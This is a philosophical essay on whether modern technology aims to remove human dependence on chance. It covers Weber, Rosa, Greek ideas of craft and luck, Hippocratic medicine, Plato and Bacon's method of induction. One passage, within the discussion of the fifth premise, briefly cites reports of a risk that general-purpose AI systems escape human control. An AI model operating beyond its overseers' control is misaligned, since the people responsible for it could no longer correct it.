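# Technology, chance and control: the idea of mastery over nature, its limits, and the fear of losing control of AI

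## What the argument says, and the terms it uses

A long line of philosophers and sociologists have argued that modern technology as a whole is driven by a wish to stop human life from depending on chance. Vaccines, dams and weather satellites do different jobs, but on this view they all serve that wish. The German sociologist Max Weber, in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, described a modern belief that people can in principle master all things by calculation. The philosophers Martin Heidegger and Hans Blumenberg later interpreted the modern relation to nature in two very different ways, and the sociologist Hartmut Rosa (2020), in *The Uncontrollability of the World*, argued that the desire for control drives modern culture. Most versions of the argument add that complete control is impossible, and some add that pursuing it produces new things that nobody controls.

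Advanced AI looks like a natural next example. Companies build it to predict and manage more than people can unaided, and researchers at some of the same companies warn that people may lose control of it. Whether AI fits the argument depends on what "chance" and "control" mean, and people on every side use both words loosely.

### One frost, seven words

Suppose a farmer plants out tomatoes in late April. On a clear, still night in the second week of May, the temperature drops below freezing and the plants die.

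The frost was *contingent*, meaning that it was neither necessary nor impossible. The farmer's choice of planting date was also contingent, since he could have waited until June, but it was not *chance*, because he made it on purpose. Chance is what happens without the people it affects intending it or being able to predict it. Unlike contingency, it is therefore relative to those people. If a reliable forecast had reached the farmer three days earlier, the same frost would not have been chance for him.

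Historians of science also have a reason to distinguish contingency from chance. In *Contingency and Natural Order in Early Modern Science*, Garau and Omodeo show that late medieval and Renaissance philosophers saw earthly nature as contingent, full of regularities that sometimes fail, yet generally rejected the idea of a nature ruled by chance, partly because they believed in providence. On their account, contingency was first understood as a property of natural things and slowly came to be seen as a shortcoming of the theories people apply to them. This difference matters for how far control can go. If nothing settled in advance whether the frost would happen, no forecast could have been certain, but if the forecaster merely had a poor theory and poor data, better ones will keep making such events less surprising.

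*Luck*, or fortune, is chance that makes someone's life or undertaking go better or worse. The same frost was bad luck for the farmer and good luck for a neighbour on higher ground, whose tomatoes survived and now sell for more. On an empty hillside, the frost was neither good nor bad luck because it affected nobody. Garau and Omodeo report that Aristotle made a similar distinction. For him, chance in the narrow sense concerns beings capable of good fortune and of action, while a tripod that falls and happens to land on its feet, ready to sit on, does so only "spontaneously".

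The economist Knight (1921) is the usual authority on the difference between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he used *risk* for uncertainty that people can measure and *uncertainty* for the kind they cannot. The farmer faces a risk if the valley's records show a killing May frost in one year out of ten, but uncertainty if he is the first person to grow tomatoes there and nobody has kept records.

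"Risk" also has other meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical senses. In the tomato example, the word can refer to the loss of the crop (an unwanted event that may or may not occur), the frost that would cause it, the one in ten probability of the loss, or the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the severity. For a crop worth €50,000, the expected loss is 0.1 × 50,000 = €5,000 a year. In the fifth sense, a farmer who knows the odds when he decides makes a decision "under risk". This is roughly Knight's sense, and the argument about technology depends on it.

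Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people hardly ever know a probability for certain outside textbook cases with fair dice and coins, so describing a decision as one "under risk" simplifies it. A farmer's estimate of one frost in ten years might rest on thirty years of records, and so on only three frosts. Bayesian decision theory also blurs the distinction. As Hansson (2004) describes this ideal of rationality in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the farmer should assign a definite probability to every statement about the world, with or without records, which leaves nothing for "uncertainty" to refer to. But much of the difference remains even if the word no longer applies. An insurer may well sell a policy based on thirty years of records, and is much less likely to sell one based on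 a newcomer's hunch.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define *control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that come true whatever anyone does, such as the sun rising, and goals that come true only by luck, such as winning a fair lottery. A farmer controls his harvest if he can decide to have tomatoes in July and then, in most years, has them. He doesn't need to control the weather to do this. Controlling the weather wouldn't be enough either, since, they remark, a farmer who can't cook stays hungry even after a great harvest.

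*Mastery of nature* is the general aim of making natural processes serve human purposes, which many writers trace to Francis Bacon in the early seventeenth century. It is wider than control of any one process, and either can exist without the other. A farmer who moves to a warmer valley gains control over his harvest without mastering nature. Conversely, a country might learn to heat all its fields and still give its farmers no say in what they plant.

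### Four responses to chance

The farmer can try to *remove* the chance. The point of a heated greenhouse is that the date of the last frost stops mattering.

He can *reduce his exposure* by growing a hardier crop such as cabbages, which survive all but the coldest nights. If such nights come in one year out of fifty, and the cabbages are worth as much as the tomatoes, his expected loss falls from €5,000 a year to €1,000. His income still depends on the weather, but far fewer nights are cold enough to reduce it.

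He can *compensate* for the loss through insurance, though this doesn't change how often the tomatoes die. An insurer with many such customers, in valleys that do not all freeze on the same night, collects a little over €5,000 a year from each and pays €50,000 to anyone who loses a crop.

Or he can *accept* the chance, plant in the open, and have a bad year about once in ten.

These responses differ in what people need to know. Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight* summarises Knight's view that people can insure against an outcome because they can determine its probability. The greenhouse and the cabbages don't require anyone to know the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about engineers, whose extra-strong beams and multiple barriers also protect against dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability. So people may most want to remove a chance when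 they cannot calculate its probability.

A safety engineer would quibble with calling the greenhouse "removal". Engineers distinguish eliminating a hazard, for example by replacing a flammable material with one that does not burn, from reducing its risk with added equipment such as fire extinguishers. They prefer elimination because an unforeseen chain of events can set off any hazard that remains. By that standard the greenhouse is added equipment. The cold air is still outside, and a power cut on a frosty night lets it in. The farmer also now depends on glass, fuel and the electricity grid instead of the May weather. "Removal" therefore describes the builder's aim, which actual greenhouses partly achieve.

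People can arrive at acceptance in two different ways, by calculation or by trust. If the greenhouse costs €8,000 a year and saves €5,000, a farmer who cares only about money will leave his tomatoes in the open, and he will build as soon as the price drops far enough. In *Tuning Back to the World* (2026), an interview with Cosenza and Gifuni, Rosa recommends trusting the world without trying to control it. He says a person cannot control what tomorrow brings but can trust in being able to respond. A farmer with this kind of trust has savings, neighbours and the skill to replant in June, and he might not build the greenhouse even if it saved more than it cost.

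### The five premises

With these terms the argument comes to five premises.

1. Much that people value depends on chance.
2. Modern technology treats this dependence as a defect and aims to remove it in general, not only where it does particular harm.
3. It proceeds by making things predictable and manipulable.
4. Complete control is unattainable, or the pursuit of it defeats itself.
5. Advanced AI is the latest case.

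Premise 1 is hard to deny for harvests and health, and it extends to science. Weber told his student audience that hard work prepares the ground for a good idea but cannot force one to come, and that an excellent researcher may never have had a valuable idea of his own. On a stronger reading of the premise, some things are valuable partly *because* nobody controls them. In *Control Everything*, a review of Rosa's book, D'Ambrosio (2021) gives the examples of the Super Bowl and love, which people would stop wanting if all unpredictability were taken away. Complete technological control would destroy something of value only on this stronger reading, because if valuable things merely happen to depend on chance, technology could remove it cleanly without any loss.

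The classic illustration of premise 3 is Weber's streetcar. The passenger does not know how the car moves and does not need to, because he can count on its behaviour. In Weber's account, he differs from people who sought to influence spirits by magic because he believes that no mysterious, incalculable forces are involved and that he could find out how the car works if he wanted to. This belief is weaker than knowledge, since a society can make its streetcars highly predictable while most of its members understand them less well than a hunter understands his own tools. D'Ambrosio reports that Rosa breaks the process down further, into making things visible, reachable, manageable and useful. On the farm, a sensor shows the temperature in the field, a remote-controlled heater puts the plants within reach at three in the morning, a thermostat keeps them warm, and the crop makes money by ripening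 before competitors' crops.

Premise 4 combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that complete control is impossible, for instance because the climate or the world economy has too many interacting parts for anyone to predict every important aspect of it. This is no reason to stop trying. Doctors will probably never prevent every death in childbirth, but each one they prevent is still a gain. The second claim is that beyond some point more effort yields *less* control, which would be a reason to stop. Rosa defends this claim in the interview with Cosenza and Gifuni, where he says that attempts to control the world generate "monsters of uncontrollability", including the financial markets. He adds that the more security devices people install in their homes, the less safe they feel. He presents this as an empirical finding but cites no study there, and if the correlation holds,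 an obvious alternative explanation is that people who already feel unsafe install more devices.

Premise 5 needs three more terms, defined here largely as in the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A trained AI system is software built around a model that its developers produced by having a program learn from data, rather than by writing out rules. An AI agent is an AI system that makes plans and carries them out over many steps, for example by creating files, using websites or delegating tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct agree with what its developers, its users or humanity intend. The glossary also defines "control" more narrowly than the definition above, as monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary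 so that it behaves as desired. For example, a farmer could control his greenhouse software in this narrower sense and still lose control of his harvest.

AI is a tempting case because people describe it in opposite ways. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a comparison of how different groups picture the future of AI, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls AI an "intelligence multiplier" that adds to human agency. It also reports a warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, that such systems could outpace human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Nearly everyone calls this a risk, but experts disagree widely about how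 likely it is, so in Knight's terms it is an uncertainty.

### Whose aim is it?

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is worded as if technology had an aim. Technology is not a person and has no aims, so either particular people have the aim or the premise must mean something else.

The most modest interpretation is that *some founders of modern science said so*. To support it, one would need passages in which Bacon or René Descartes sets out the aim for nature as a whole, and evidence that they wanted power over chance and not simply relief from hunger and disease. Other early scientists had different aims. Weber recalls the naturalist Jan Swammerdam, who offered the anatomy of a louse as proof of God's providence, and says that for Leonardo da Vinci and others like him science was the path to true art. Even if Bacon clearly stated the aim, that would be little evidence about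 the aims of an engineer today who has never read him.

A bolder interpretation, held by Rosa, is that *modern societies are driven by the desire for control*, whatever the founders wrote. Supporting it requires comparisons of behaviour between periods and between societies, and cases in which people pursue control further than profit, comfort or safety can explain. Rosa's own example in the interview, the wish to set a room to 21.3 degrees and not just 21, is not such a case, because comfort explains it well enough. Weber is hard to cite in support, because he traces the decline of magic back through millennia of Western culture, and a tendency that old cannot be peculiar to modernity, though it may have grown much stronger. A defender of this interpretation must also explain why insurance, lotteries and professional sport flourish in modern societies, since all of them leave a good deal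 of chance in place.

The boldest interpretation is that *technology as such consists in the pursuit of control*, whatever anyone intends. The French thinker Jacques Ellul comes close to this. He denied that technology is a neutral set of tools and, as *Totalitarian Technics* (2025) summarizes him, described it as an autonomous force that shapes human life and perception in its own image. This thesis needs an argument about what technology is, one that withstands counterexamples. Surveys and spending figures cannot establish it. Some critics reject its basic premise. The Distributed AI Research Institute, according to *The Stories We Govern By*, denies that technology is ever independent of politics.

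The hardier crop is a counterexample to the thesis. Plant breeding is a technology, but it leaves the farmer dependent on the weather. A defender of the thesis can reply that the breeder controls the plant. But if that counts as control, so does almost anything people do on purpose. The thesis then becomes true by definition and no longer distinguishes the greenhouse from the insurance policy. A version worth defending would have to define technology without mentioning control and then show that the pursuit of control follows.

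The meaning of premise 5 also depends on the choice between these interpretations. If only the founders had the aim, we can't infer anything from it about the people who now build AI. If modern societies have it, AI developers probably share it, and evidence about what they want and do could confirm or undermine the claim. If technology as such consists in pursuing the aim, every AI system is an instance of that pursuit, even one built to leave more to chance.

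## Craft and luck in Greek thought

The wish to escape luck appears often in Greek writing of the fifth and fourth centuries BC. Writers of that period contrasted *tyche* (luck or chance) with *techne*, usually translated as "craft" or "art", a teachable, reasoned skill that reliably produces a result. According to Fischerová's *La technicité de la médecine hippocratique et ses limites*, the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer saw the Greek discovery of techne, and its use in medicine, as the first decisive step towards everything essential to Western civilization. If he was right, the history of the desire for control begins about two thousand years before Bacon.

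### What Aristotle meant by chance

In *Physics, Book II*, Aristotle begins his discussion of chance with an argument that it does not exist. A man goes to the market and unexpectedly meets someone he wanted to see. People call this chance, but the cause of his being there was that he wanted to buy something. Every other supposed case of chance seems to have an ordinary cause too.

Aristotle thinks chance is real even though there are always causes. His example is a man collecting money for a feast, who goes somewhere for another reason and happens to get the money there. Later writers often combine this example with another, producing a story about a man who goes to market to shop and runs into his debtor. On Aristotle's account, this meeting is chance because the man went for something else, but would have gone to collect the money if he had known his debtor would be there. It also matters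 that he doesn't normally collect debts at the market. If he went every week to collect from the same debtor at the same stall, nobody would call their meeting chance.

Aristotle therefore describes chance as an *incidental* cause. A builder builds a house because he knows how to build. If he also plays the flute, then a flute-player built the house, but his flute-playing does not explain how it was built. Similarly, the shopping trip led to the money, although shopping has nothing to do with debts. The man might equally have come to avoid somebody or to see a show, and because the list of possible reasons is endless, chance seems impossible to understand. Aristotle allows that some incidental facts are more relevant than others. For example, fresh air may have helped a patient recover, but his haircut did not.

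As with the farmer's frost, the right knowledge would have taken the chance out of this meeting. Craft is one form of such knowledge. In his ethics, Aristotle defines it as a capacity to make things that involves true reasoning. It applies only to things that can either exist or not exist, and whose origin is in the maker, not in the thing made. This excludes what is necessarily so, such as the angles of a triangle adding up to two right angles, and what grows naturally, such as an olive tree from an olive seed. Craft and luck therefore both deal with contingent things. Aristotle quotes a line by the tragic poet Agathon, which Classical Wisdom's *Nicomachean Ethics Book VI* gives as "art loves chance and chance loves art".

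He doesn't explain the line, which has two possible readings. Craft and luck may be rival explanations of the same result, since a pot can turn out well through the potter's skill or through a lucky slip of the hand. Or they may work together, as when a cook adds the wrong ingredient to a stew by accident, likes the taste and makes it that way from then on.

### Do patients recover by luck?

Greek doctors had to defend medicine as a craft because their critics said that patients recovered by luck. *On the Art*, a speech in defence of medicine, belongs to the Hippocratic Corpus, a collection of about sixty medical treatises traditionally credited to Hippocrates but written by many different people. The encyclopaedia article *Hippocratic Corpus* reports that the critics thought medicine did no better against disease than chance, and that doctors made this charge easier by refusing patients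 they judged incurable. Rebollo, in *Considerações sobre o estabelecimento da medicina no tratado hipocrático*, says the treatise's themes include the opposition between tyche (luck) and techne (craft) and the idea that doctors know causes and can make predictions.

Critics of medicine reasoned that since some treated patients die, those who recover must owe it to luck. *On the Art* accepts that luck plays a part, but replies that good luck mostly follows good treatment and bad luck mostly follows bad treatment. People who recover without a doctor are a harder case for this argument. The treatise says they must have done something, such as fasting, resting or taking baths, and hit on the right treatment without knowing it. It also denies that anything happens "by itself", since everything has a cause, and it holds that medicine is the knowledge of such causes. When patients die under treatment,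 it considers it more likely that they disobeyed the doctor than that the doctor gave the wrong orders.

This is not a strong defence. He credits medicine with the recoveries of people who never saw a doctor and explains away most deaths, so it is hard to see what result could count against him. His point about causes doesn't exclude luck either. Aristotle's shopper had a reason for going to the market and still met his debtor by chance, and a patient could likewise recover by chance after a doctor's treatment.

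Another Hippocratic treatise, *On Ancient Medicine* (in the *Complete Works of Hippocrates*), makes a better argument. It argues that if medicine were not a real craft, all practitioners would be equally ignorant and chance would direct everything that happens to the sick, but some practitioners are much better than others. Real medical knowledge would produce such differences, though luck can also make some doctors look better. Suppose a hundred healers each treat ten patients, and every patient has an even chance of recovery whatever the healer does. About five of the healers will still see eight or more of their patients recover. To rule out luck, one would have to check whether the same healers keep doing better, or whether their pupils do.

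Hippocratic writers disagreed about how complete medicine already was. *Places in Man*, as quoted by Today in Science History, says that the whole of medicine has been established and that its principles have "very little need of good luck". *On Ancient Medicine* expects more discoveries from people who build on the old ones. It admits that medicine is too inexact to find the best treatment every time, but argues that this is no reason to reject it or to attribute its successes to chance.

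### Doing everything right and failing

Later Greek commentators called crafts like medicine and navigation *stochastic*, from a verb for aiming at a target. A carpenter who makes no mistakes ends up with a table, but a helmsman can make no mistakes and still lose the ship. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that the job of medicine is to bring a patient as far towards health as possible, not to make him healthy, and that a doctor can give good treatment to someone who will never recover.

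These crafts differ from carpentry mainly in how much of the situation the practitioner controls. The carpenter chooses his wood, and it stays where he puts it. A Greek doctor couldn't see inside a living patient, and he needed favorable circumstances and the cooperation of the patient and attendants. In the *Philebus*, Plato similarly treats building, which uses rulers and compasses, as more exact than medicine, farming, navigation or generalship, which rely partly on guesswork.

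This makes a practitioner hard to judge by a single result. If a patient dies, the doctor may have poured out the wrong dose, which is Aristotle's example of a mistake in a craft, or he may have done everything anyone could. A bad doctor can claim the second. One partial remedy is to predict the outcome. Hippocratic doctors valued being able to foretell who would live and who would die, partly because it protected them from blame. Another is to look at many cases. A helmsman who brings home 95 ships out of 100, where untrained men bring home 60, has control in the sense of reliably achieving attainable goals, even though he can't promise any particular passenger a safe arrival.

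### Plato's craft of measuring pleasures

People can't learn how to live from any of these crafts. In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb in 1924, and also by Benjamin Jowett), Socrates suggests a craft that would teach this. He is talking to Protagoras, a paid teacher who claims that virtue can be taught. Protagoras has already argued that people pity those who suffer from nature or chance but do not scold them. Since people do scold wrongdoers, he says, they must believe that virtue comes from effort and teaching.

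Socrates starts from the common experience of being "overcome by pleasure", in which someone knows that an action is bad and does it anyway. He argues that this description cannot be right:

1. People call a pleasure bad only because it brings pain later or costs them greater pleasures. They call painful things such as surgery good only because they lead to pleasure or relief. So "good" means pleasant on balance, and "bad" means painful on balance.
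2. Someone who is overcome by pleasure is therefore overcome by something good. This makes sense only if he is accepting a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good.
3. Nobody does that knowingly. But pleasures and pains look larger when they are near, just as physical objects do.
4. So the person has measured badly, and a craft of measuring pleasures and pains would save him.

Suppose another bottle of wine would give a person 4 units of pleasure tonight and 6 units of pain tomorrow. Drinking it would leave him 2 units worse off. But if tomorrow's pain looks half its real size tonight, he compares 4 units with 3 and opens the bottle. Someone with the measuring craft would correct for the distance in time and leave the bottle closed. Socrates says this craft would give the soul rest and save our lives, but he puts off saying what the craft is.

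In this passage Socrates contrasts measurement with the power of appearances, but he doesn't mention luck. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum connected the passage to luck in *The Fragility of Goodness*, a study of how Greek tragedians and philosophers responded to luck. In the opening chapter, *Luck and ethics*, Nussbaum (1986) uses "luck" for whatever happens to a person without their own agency, whether or not it has a cause. She describes three ways in which luck can damage a life. People can lose what they love, such as friends or a place in politics. Two things they love can make incompatible demands, so that they have to betray one. And their own passions can carry them away. In her later chapter on the dialogue, *The Protagoras: A Science of Practical Reasoning*, she argues that for Plato a main task of philosophy was to end this exposure to luck.

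Nussbaum identifies four marks of a craft in Greek discussions. A craft is general, so a doctor can treat a type of fever and not just one man's fever. It can be taught, it is precise, and its practitioners can explain why their methods work. Measuring has all four marks. If people could measure every good as an amount of pleasure, they could resolve any conflict between two goods by choosing the larger amount, and make up for any loss with an equal amount of something else. Nussbaum also thinks that people who came to see all goods this way would have weaker irrational desires.

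Being safe in this way would require giving up a great deal. Suppose a friend worth 10 units to someone moves abroad, and a new friend also worth 10 units arrives the next day. By this measure nothing is lost, but most people would doubt that someone who felt this way had ever had a friend. Nussbaum borrows the poet Pindar's comparison of human excellence to a growing vine. A vine needs dew and care, and a sudden frost can harm it. If nothing could harm it, it would no longer have the beauty of a living plant. *Friendship and Tragedy*, a review of the book in First Things, concludes that people should not control everything even if they could.

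This gives limited support to the stronger reading of the argument's first premise, that some things are valuable partly because nobody controls them. Caring about a particular friend means that one can lose her, but it doesn't follow that the danger is itself valuable. Getting her vaccinated makes the friendship depend less on luck without making it worse, whereas being willing to accept a replacement for her would ruin it.

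In *Rational Self-Sufficiency and Greek Ethics*, White (1988) objects that Nussbaum has misread the dialogue. White argues that Socrates shows only that people do what they believe to be best when they act freely. Their beliefs can still change for accidental reasons, so the theory protects nobody from contingency. White adds that, on Plato's account, people already weigh pleasures against pains, so Plato is only recommending that they do it accurately, not offering a new way of making decisions.

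White is right that measuring pleasures does not prevent shipwrecks or plagues. His second point is weaker, because Socrates thinks people ruin their lives by measuring inaccurately, and a craft that corrected this would change a lot. It would even remove one kind of luck, since without the craft, what a person does depends partly on which temptation happens to be nearby. But this is much less than safety from luck in general, and the passage does not fully support Nussbaum's reading.

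Nussbaum's reading of Plato's *Republic* connects the value of philosophical thinking with its stability. White similarly objects that something can be good in all circumstances and still be easy to lose. Plato warns that bad influences can draw a philosopher away from philosophy, and that watching tragedies can corrupt even good people. A reviewer of the 2001 edition, in *The Fragility of Goodness* (2002), doubts that readers can simply treat what Socrates says in the dialogues as Plato's own opinion.

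### The ode on man

Sophocles had described both the power of craft and its limits decades earlier, in a choral song in *Antigone*, first performed around 441 BC. The chorus calls human beings the most *deinos* of all things, which means both wonderful and terrible. They cross the winter sea, wear down the earth with their ploughs, catch birds and fish, and tame horses and bulls. They have taught themselves speech, city life, and how to shelter from frost and rain. They have found cures for diseases that once seemed hopeless, and they have some resource for whatever the future brings.

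The chorus says that death is the one thing people cannot escape. It adds that their great skill leads them sometimes to evil and sometimes to good, depending on whether they respect the laws of their country and the justice of the gods. This second limit differs from the first because better craft would not remove it. A good shipbuilder, for example, can build for pirates as well as traders.

The plot adds luck to these limits. Creon, the ruler of Thebes, forbids anyone to bury his nephew Polyneices, who died attacking the city. Antigone buries her brother anyway, and Creon condemns her. His son Haemon urges him to give way, warning that a sailor who never slackens his sail capsizes. Creon changes his mind too late and loses his son and his wife. A messenger then says that fortune raises and sinks people every day, and that no prophet can tell them what will last. Nussbaum treats the flexibility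 that Haemon and the prophet Tiresias recommend as a model of practical reason. A review of the 2001 edition objects that the two go beyond advising flexibility, because they tell Creon plainly that he is wrong.

### Were the ancients more modest?

The Greek evidence doesn't fit well with the common contrast between ancients who accepted fate and moderns who want to control everything. *Places in Man* claims that medicine hardly needs luck any more, and Socrates wanted a craft that would save people's lives. Around 300 BC, Epicurus went further, claiming that chance hinders a wise man in only a few things, while reason governs the most important ones (quoted in Pacatus, *Luck*, 2024).

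Shew (2008), in *The Phenomenon of Chance in Ancient Greek Thought*, argues that Plato and Aristotle took chance more seriously than many later philosophers did. Her list of those who played it down begins with Boethius, in the early sixth century, and includes Descartes, Spinoza and Kant, so the difference is not simply between ancient and modern thinkers.

The difference lies more in how people hoped to defeat luck. Epicurus advised them to want little that luck could take away. Socrates wanted them to judge their pleasures correctly. Both proposed to change the person rather than the outside world. Doctors and helmsmen did work on the outside world, but each within a single craft, and a helmsman aimed to survive storms rather than prevent them.

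Many Greek writers also thought that nature set the standard for craft. Aristotle says that art partly imitates nature and partly completes what nature cannot finish. The Hippocratic *Precepts* describes good medicine as "preserving rather than altering nature" (translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *End of the Year Health Advice*, 2018). *On the Art* says that anyone who demands from a craft what lies outside its power is closer to madness than to ignorance. Sophocles gives a different picture of craft, in which ploughmen wear down the earth year after year, but even the chorus that admires them doesn't propose to eliminate luck.

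The Greeks also had no general method for producing new crafts. *On Ancient Medicine* comes closest, as it confidently predicts that careful work will lead to further discoveries, but it discusses only medicine. None of these writers complains, as Francis Bacon later would, that earlier inventions had mostly come by luck.

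## Mastery of nature in Bacon and Descartes

Francis Bacon (1561–1626) was an English lawyer and politician who rose to be Lord Chancellor and wrote philosophy alongside his public career. He planned a six-part work, the *Great Instauration* (roughly, "great renewal"), to restart the sciences from the beginning, but finished only some of it. The best-known part is the *Novum Organum* (1620), two books of numbered aphorisms on how to investigate nature. René Descartes, a generation younger, expressed a similar hope for mastery over nature in one famous sentence. Historians disagree about why this aim arose when it did, but they usually start from these two men.

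### Inventions that came by luck

Bacon complained that the sciences of his day invented nothing and only arranged what people had already found by chance or by trial and error. His favourite examples were gunpowder, silk and the magnetic compass. Before gunpowder, he says, anyone who tried to imagine a machine for knocking down walls from a distance would have thought of a bigger catapult, not an explosion. Anyone looking for a thread finer than linen would have thought of plants or feathers, and people would have laughed at a man who suggested a worm. Nobody could have reasoned their way to these inventions from what they already knew, so the inventions had to wait for a chance discovery.

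Printing bothered Bacon for a different reason. People went without it for centuries, even though it depends only on movable letters and an ink thick enough not to run, rather than on any surprising property of nature.

Bacon finds this encouraging, because if people discovered so much while busy with other things, they should discover far more by looking. He allows that someone may occasionally stumble on something a careful search has missed, but he expects searching to find more overall. He also thinks the search has to be orderly. He compares people who try things without any order to men feeling their way around a dark room, who would do better to light a candle first.

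Bacon also wanted discovery to depend less on talent. Drawing a perfect circle freehand takes a rare gift, but almost anyone can draw one with a pair of compasses, and he thought his method would give the mind similar help. Whether a country has a genius in a given century is partly luck, so this too would make knowledge less dependent on chance. He credited the method itself to good luck and the age he lived in, not to his own ability. This didn't contradict his aim of ending the reliance on luck, since the method only had to be found once.

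### Commanding nature by obeying it

In the third aphorism of *Novum Organum*, Bacon claims that human knowledge and human power "meet in one", because people who don't know a cause cannot produce its effect. The same fact serves as both an explanation and an instruction. For example, someone who knows that rubbing makes things hot can explain why an axle is warm, and can also warm their hands by rubbing them together.

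Bacon says that people can command nature only by obeying it. A miller who wants a river to grind his corn, for example, has to put the wheel where the water falls. In the next aphorism Bacon adds that people can only bring bodies together or move them apart, and that nature, working inside them, does the rest. Obeying nature in this sense means adapting to how it works in order to use it. This doesn't require humility, although many of Bacon's defenders quote the word "obey" because it sounds humble.

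Taken literally, the claim that nobody can produce an effect without knowing its cause is false, and Bacon's own examples refute it. Gunners fired cannon without knowing why powder explodes, and sailors steered by the compass with no good theory of magnetism. Bacon gives a better version in the second book, where he says that the most useful rule for producing something would be both certain and free. It would never fail, and it would not tie people to one set of materials, which they might not have. The gunners' recipe for powder was not free in this sense, because it gave them no way to find a substitute if they ran out of saltpetre.

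### What is heat?

Bacon demonstrates his method by asking what heat is. He uses three lists to search for the *form* of heat, by which he means the law that governs it, not an abstract idea. The form must be present wherever there is heat and absent wherever there is none, and it must increase and decrease with the heat.

Bacon's table of presence lists twenty-seven hot things that are otherwise as different as possible, including sunlight, lightning, boiling water, sparks from a flint, quicklime sprinkled with water, damp hay that catches fire in the stack, and fresh horse dung.

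The table of absence includes only things that are not hot but are closely related to hot things, because a full list of things that are not hot would never end. For example, it lists moonlight as a counterpart to sunlight, and glow-worms and glowing rotten wood as counterparts to flames.

The table of degrees lists cases in which heat varies. Animals grow hotter with exercise and fever, bellows make a fire hotter, and an anvil warms under the hammer.

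Bacon then crosses out candidates. If a property is missing from even one hot thing, or present in one cold thing, or decreases while the heat increases, it cannot be the form of heat. He lists fourteen rejections, of which these are typical:

| Candidate | Cases that rule it out |
| --- | --- |
| Brightness | Boiling water is hot but does not glow; moonlight is bright but not hot |
| Thinness of the material | Glowing gold is dense but hot; air is thin but usually cold |
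| Something found only in earthly matter | The sun's rays are hot |
| A substance that passes from hot things to cold ones | Hot iron heats other things without losing weight |

After this, Bacon makes a first guess, which he calls the "first vintage". He proposes that heat is a kind of motion in which the small particles of a body push outwards while something holds them back. As evidence, he notes that flames and boiling water are always moving, that hammering and blowing increase heat, and that a burning wick goes out when someone presses down on it. He then restates the guess as an instruction, saying that if someone starts an expanding motion inside a body and checks it so that it turns back on itself, the body will become hot, whatever it is made of.

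Bacon's method is supposed to replace luck with knowledge of forms. Someone who knows only that rubbing dry sticks makes fire needs dry sticks to make it, but someone who knew the form of heat could look for any way of agitating the particles of any material, including ways nobody had tried. In the first book, Bacon says that nature's remaining secrets would emerge on their own over many ages and that his method will only speed this up. In the second, however, he says that someone who knows the forms can do things that accident and ordinary experimenting would never have brought about.

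Bacon's guess about heat was a good one, since physicists today also explain heat by the motion of particles, though without the outward push and upward tendency he thought he saw in it. He gives his tables too much credit for the guess, because eliminating nineteen of twenty candidates leaves the right one only if it was on the list. Bacon knew this, and he admits that the elimination cannot be complete at first, partly because notions like "thinness" are still vague. He promises nine further aids to the understanding but wrote only one.

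Bacon also did not get from the tables to his answer by elimination alone. He had rejected the expansion of a whole body, because red-hot iron doesn't visibly swell. He then supposed that the expansion takes place in particles too small to see. Someone with less imagination might not have taken this inspired step from the same tables, and the method was supposed to make such differences between people matter less.

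Bacon's data were also poor. His list of hot things includes wool, strong vinegar and bitter cold, because each can produce a warm or burning feeling. He admits the problem and repeatedly writes "let trial be made" next to doubtful entries. For a long time, inventors also made very little use of the correct idea that heat is motion. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, more than a century before most physicists accepted that idea.

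One part of the method did remove luck from research. Bacon distinguishes experiments "of fruit", which aim at a useful result, from experiments "of light", which aim only to find a cause, and he says that experiments of light never fail. For example, he suggests focusing moonlight through a burning glass onto a simple thermometer to see whether it registers any warmth. Any clear result answers the question, whereas an alchemist trying to make gold succeeds only if he gets gold. But experiments of light can't guarantee that useful inventions will follow.

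### The third ambition

Near the end of the first book, Bacon ranks three kinds of ambition. Some people want more power for themselves in their own country, which he calls vulgar. Others want their country to have more power over other nations, which he considers more dignified but just as greedy. The noblest ambition is to extend "the power and dominion of the human race itself over the universe". He ranks this highest because inventions can benefit everyone and last for ever, while political reforms help one place for a few generations and seldom come without violence.

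Bacon even says that discoveries harm no one. This is strange, because in the same aphorism he names gunpowder, along with printing and the compass, as one of three inventions that changed the world. A cannon extends one king's power over another, which is the greedy kind of ambition. Bacon answers that people can misuse any good thing, including intelligence, strength and light. He says humanity should recover the right over nature that God gave it, and that sound reason and true religion will govern how people use it. He offers no argument for this prediction. In the preface to the *Great Instauration* (in *The Works of Francis Bacon*), he gives advice instead. He asks his readers to seek knowledge for the benefit of life and not for profit, fame or power, and to govern it by charity, because the angels fell through their lust for power.

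Bacon's *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story published after his death by his chaplain William Rawley, describes a society that has put the programme into practice. Sailors blown off course in the Pacific by contrary winds find an unknown island called Bensalem. The island's most honoured institution is a research college, Salomon's House. One of its members says the college's purpose is to know the causes of things and to enlarge human empire, "to the effecting of all things possible" (quoted in the Francis Bacon Research Trust's *Francis Bacons New Atlantis*, 2020).

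The college's staff carry out the method of the heat tables. Twelve fellows travel abroad in disguise to collect books and experiments, others try new experiments, three arrange the results in tables, and three more turn them into general laws. The college can make fruit ripen earlier or later than its season. It also breeds new kinds of small creatures, and its spokesman stresses that the fellows don't do this by chance, because they know beforehand which mixture will produce which creature.

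Bacon favours directed search, but Salomon's House has only thirty-six fellows. Suppose a country has a million craftsmen, and each has one chance in a million of stumbling on something important in a given year. Together they will make about one such discovery a year. To match them, each fellow would have to be nearly 28,000 times as likely to succeed as a craftsman. The fellows might manage this, since the craftsmen aren't looking for discoveries and most of them do the same things every day. But when enough people have a small chance of discovering something by luck, their combined output is harder to match than Bacon suggests.

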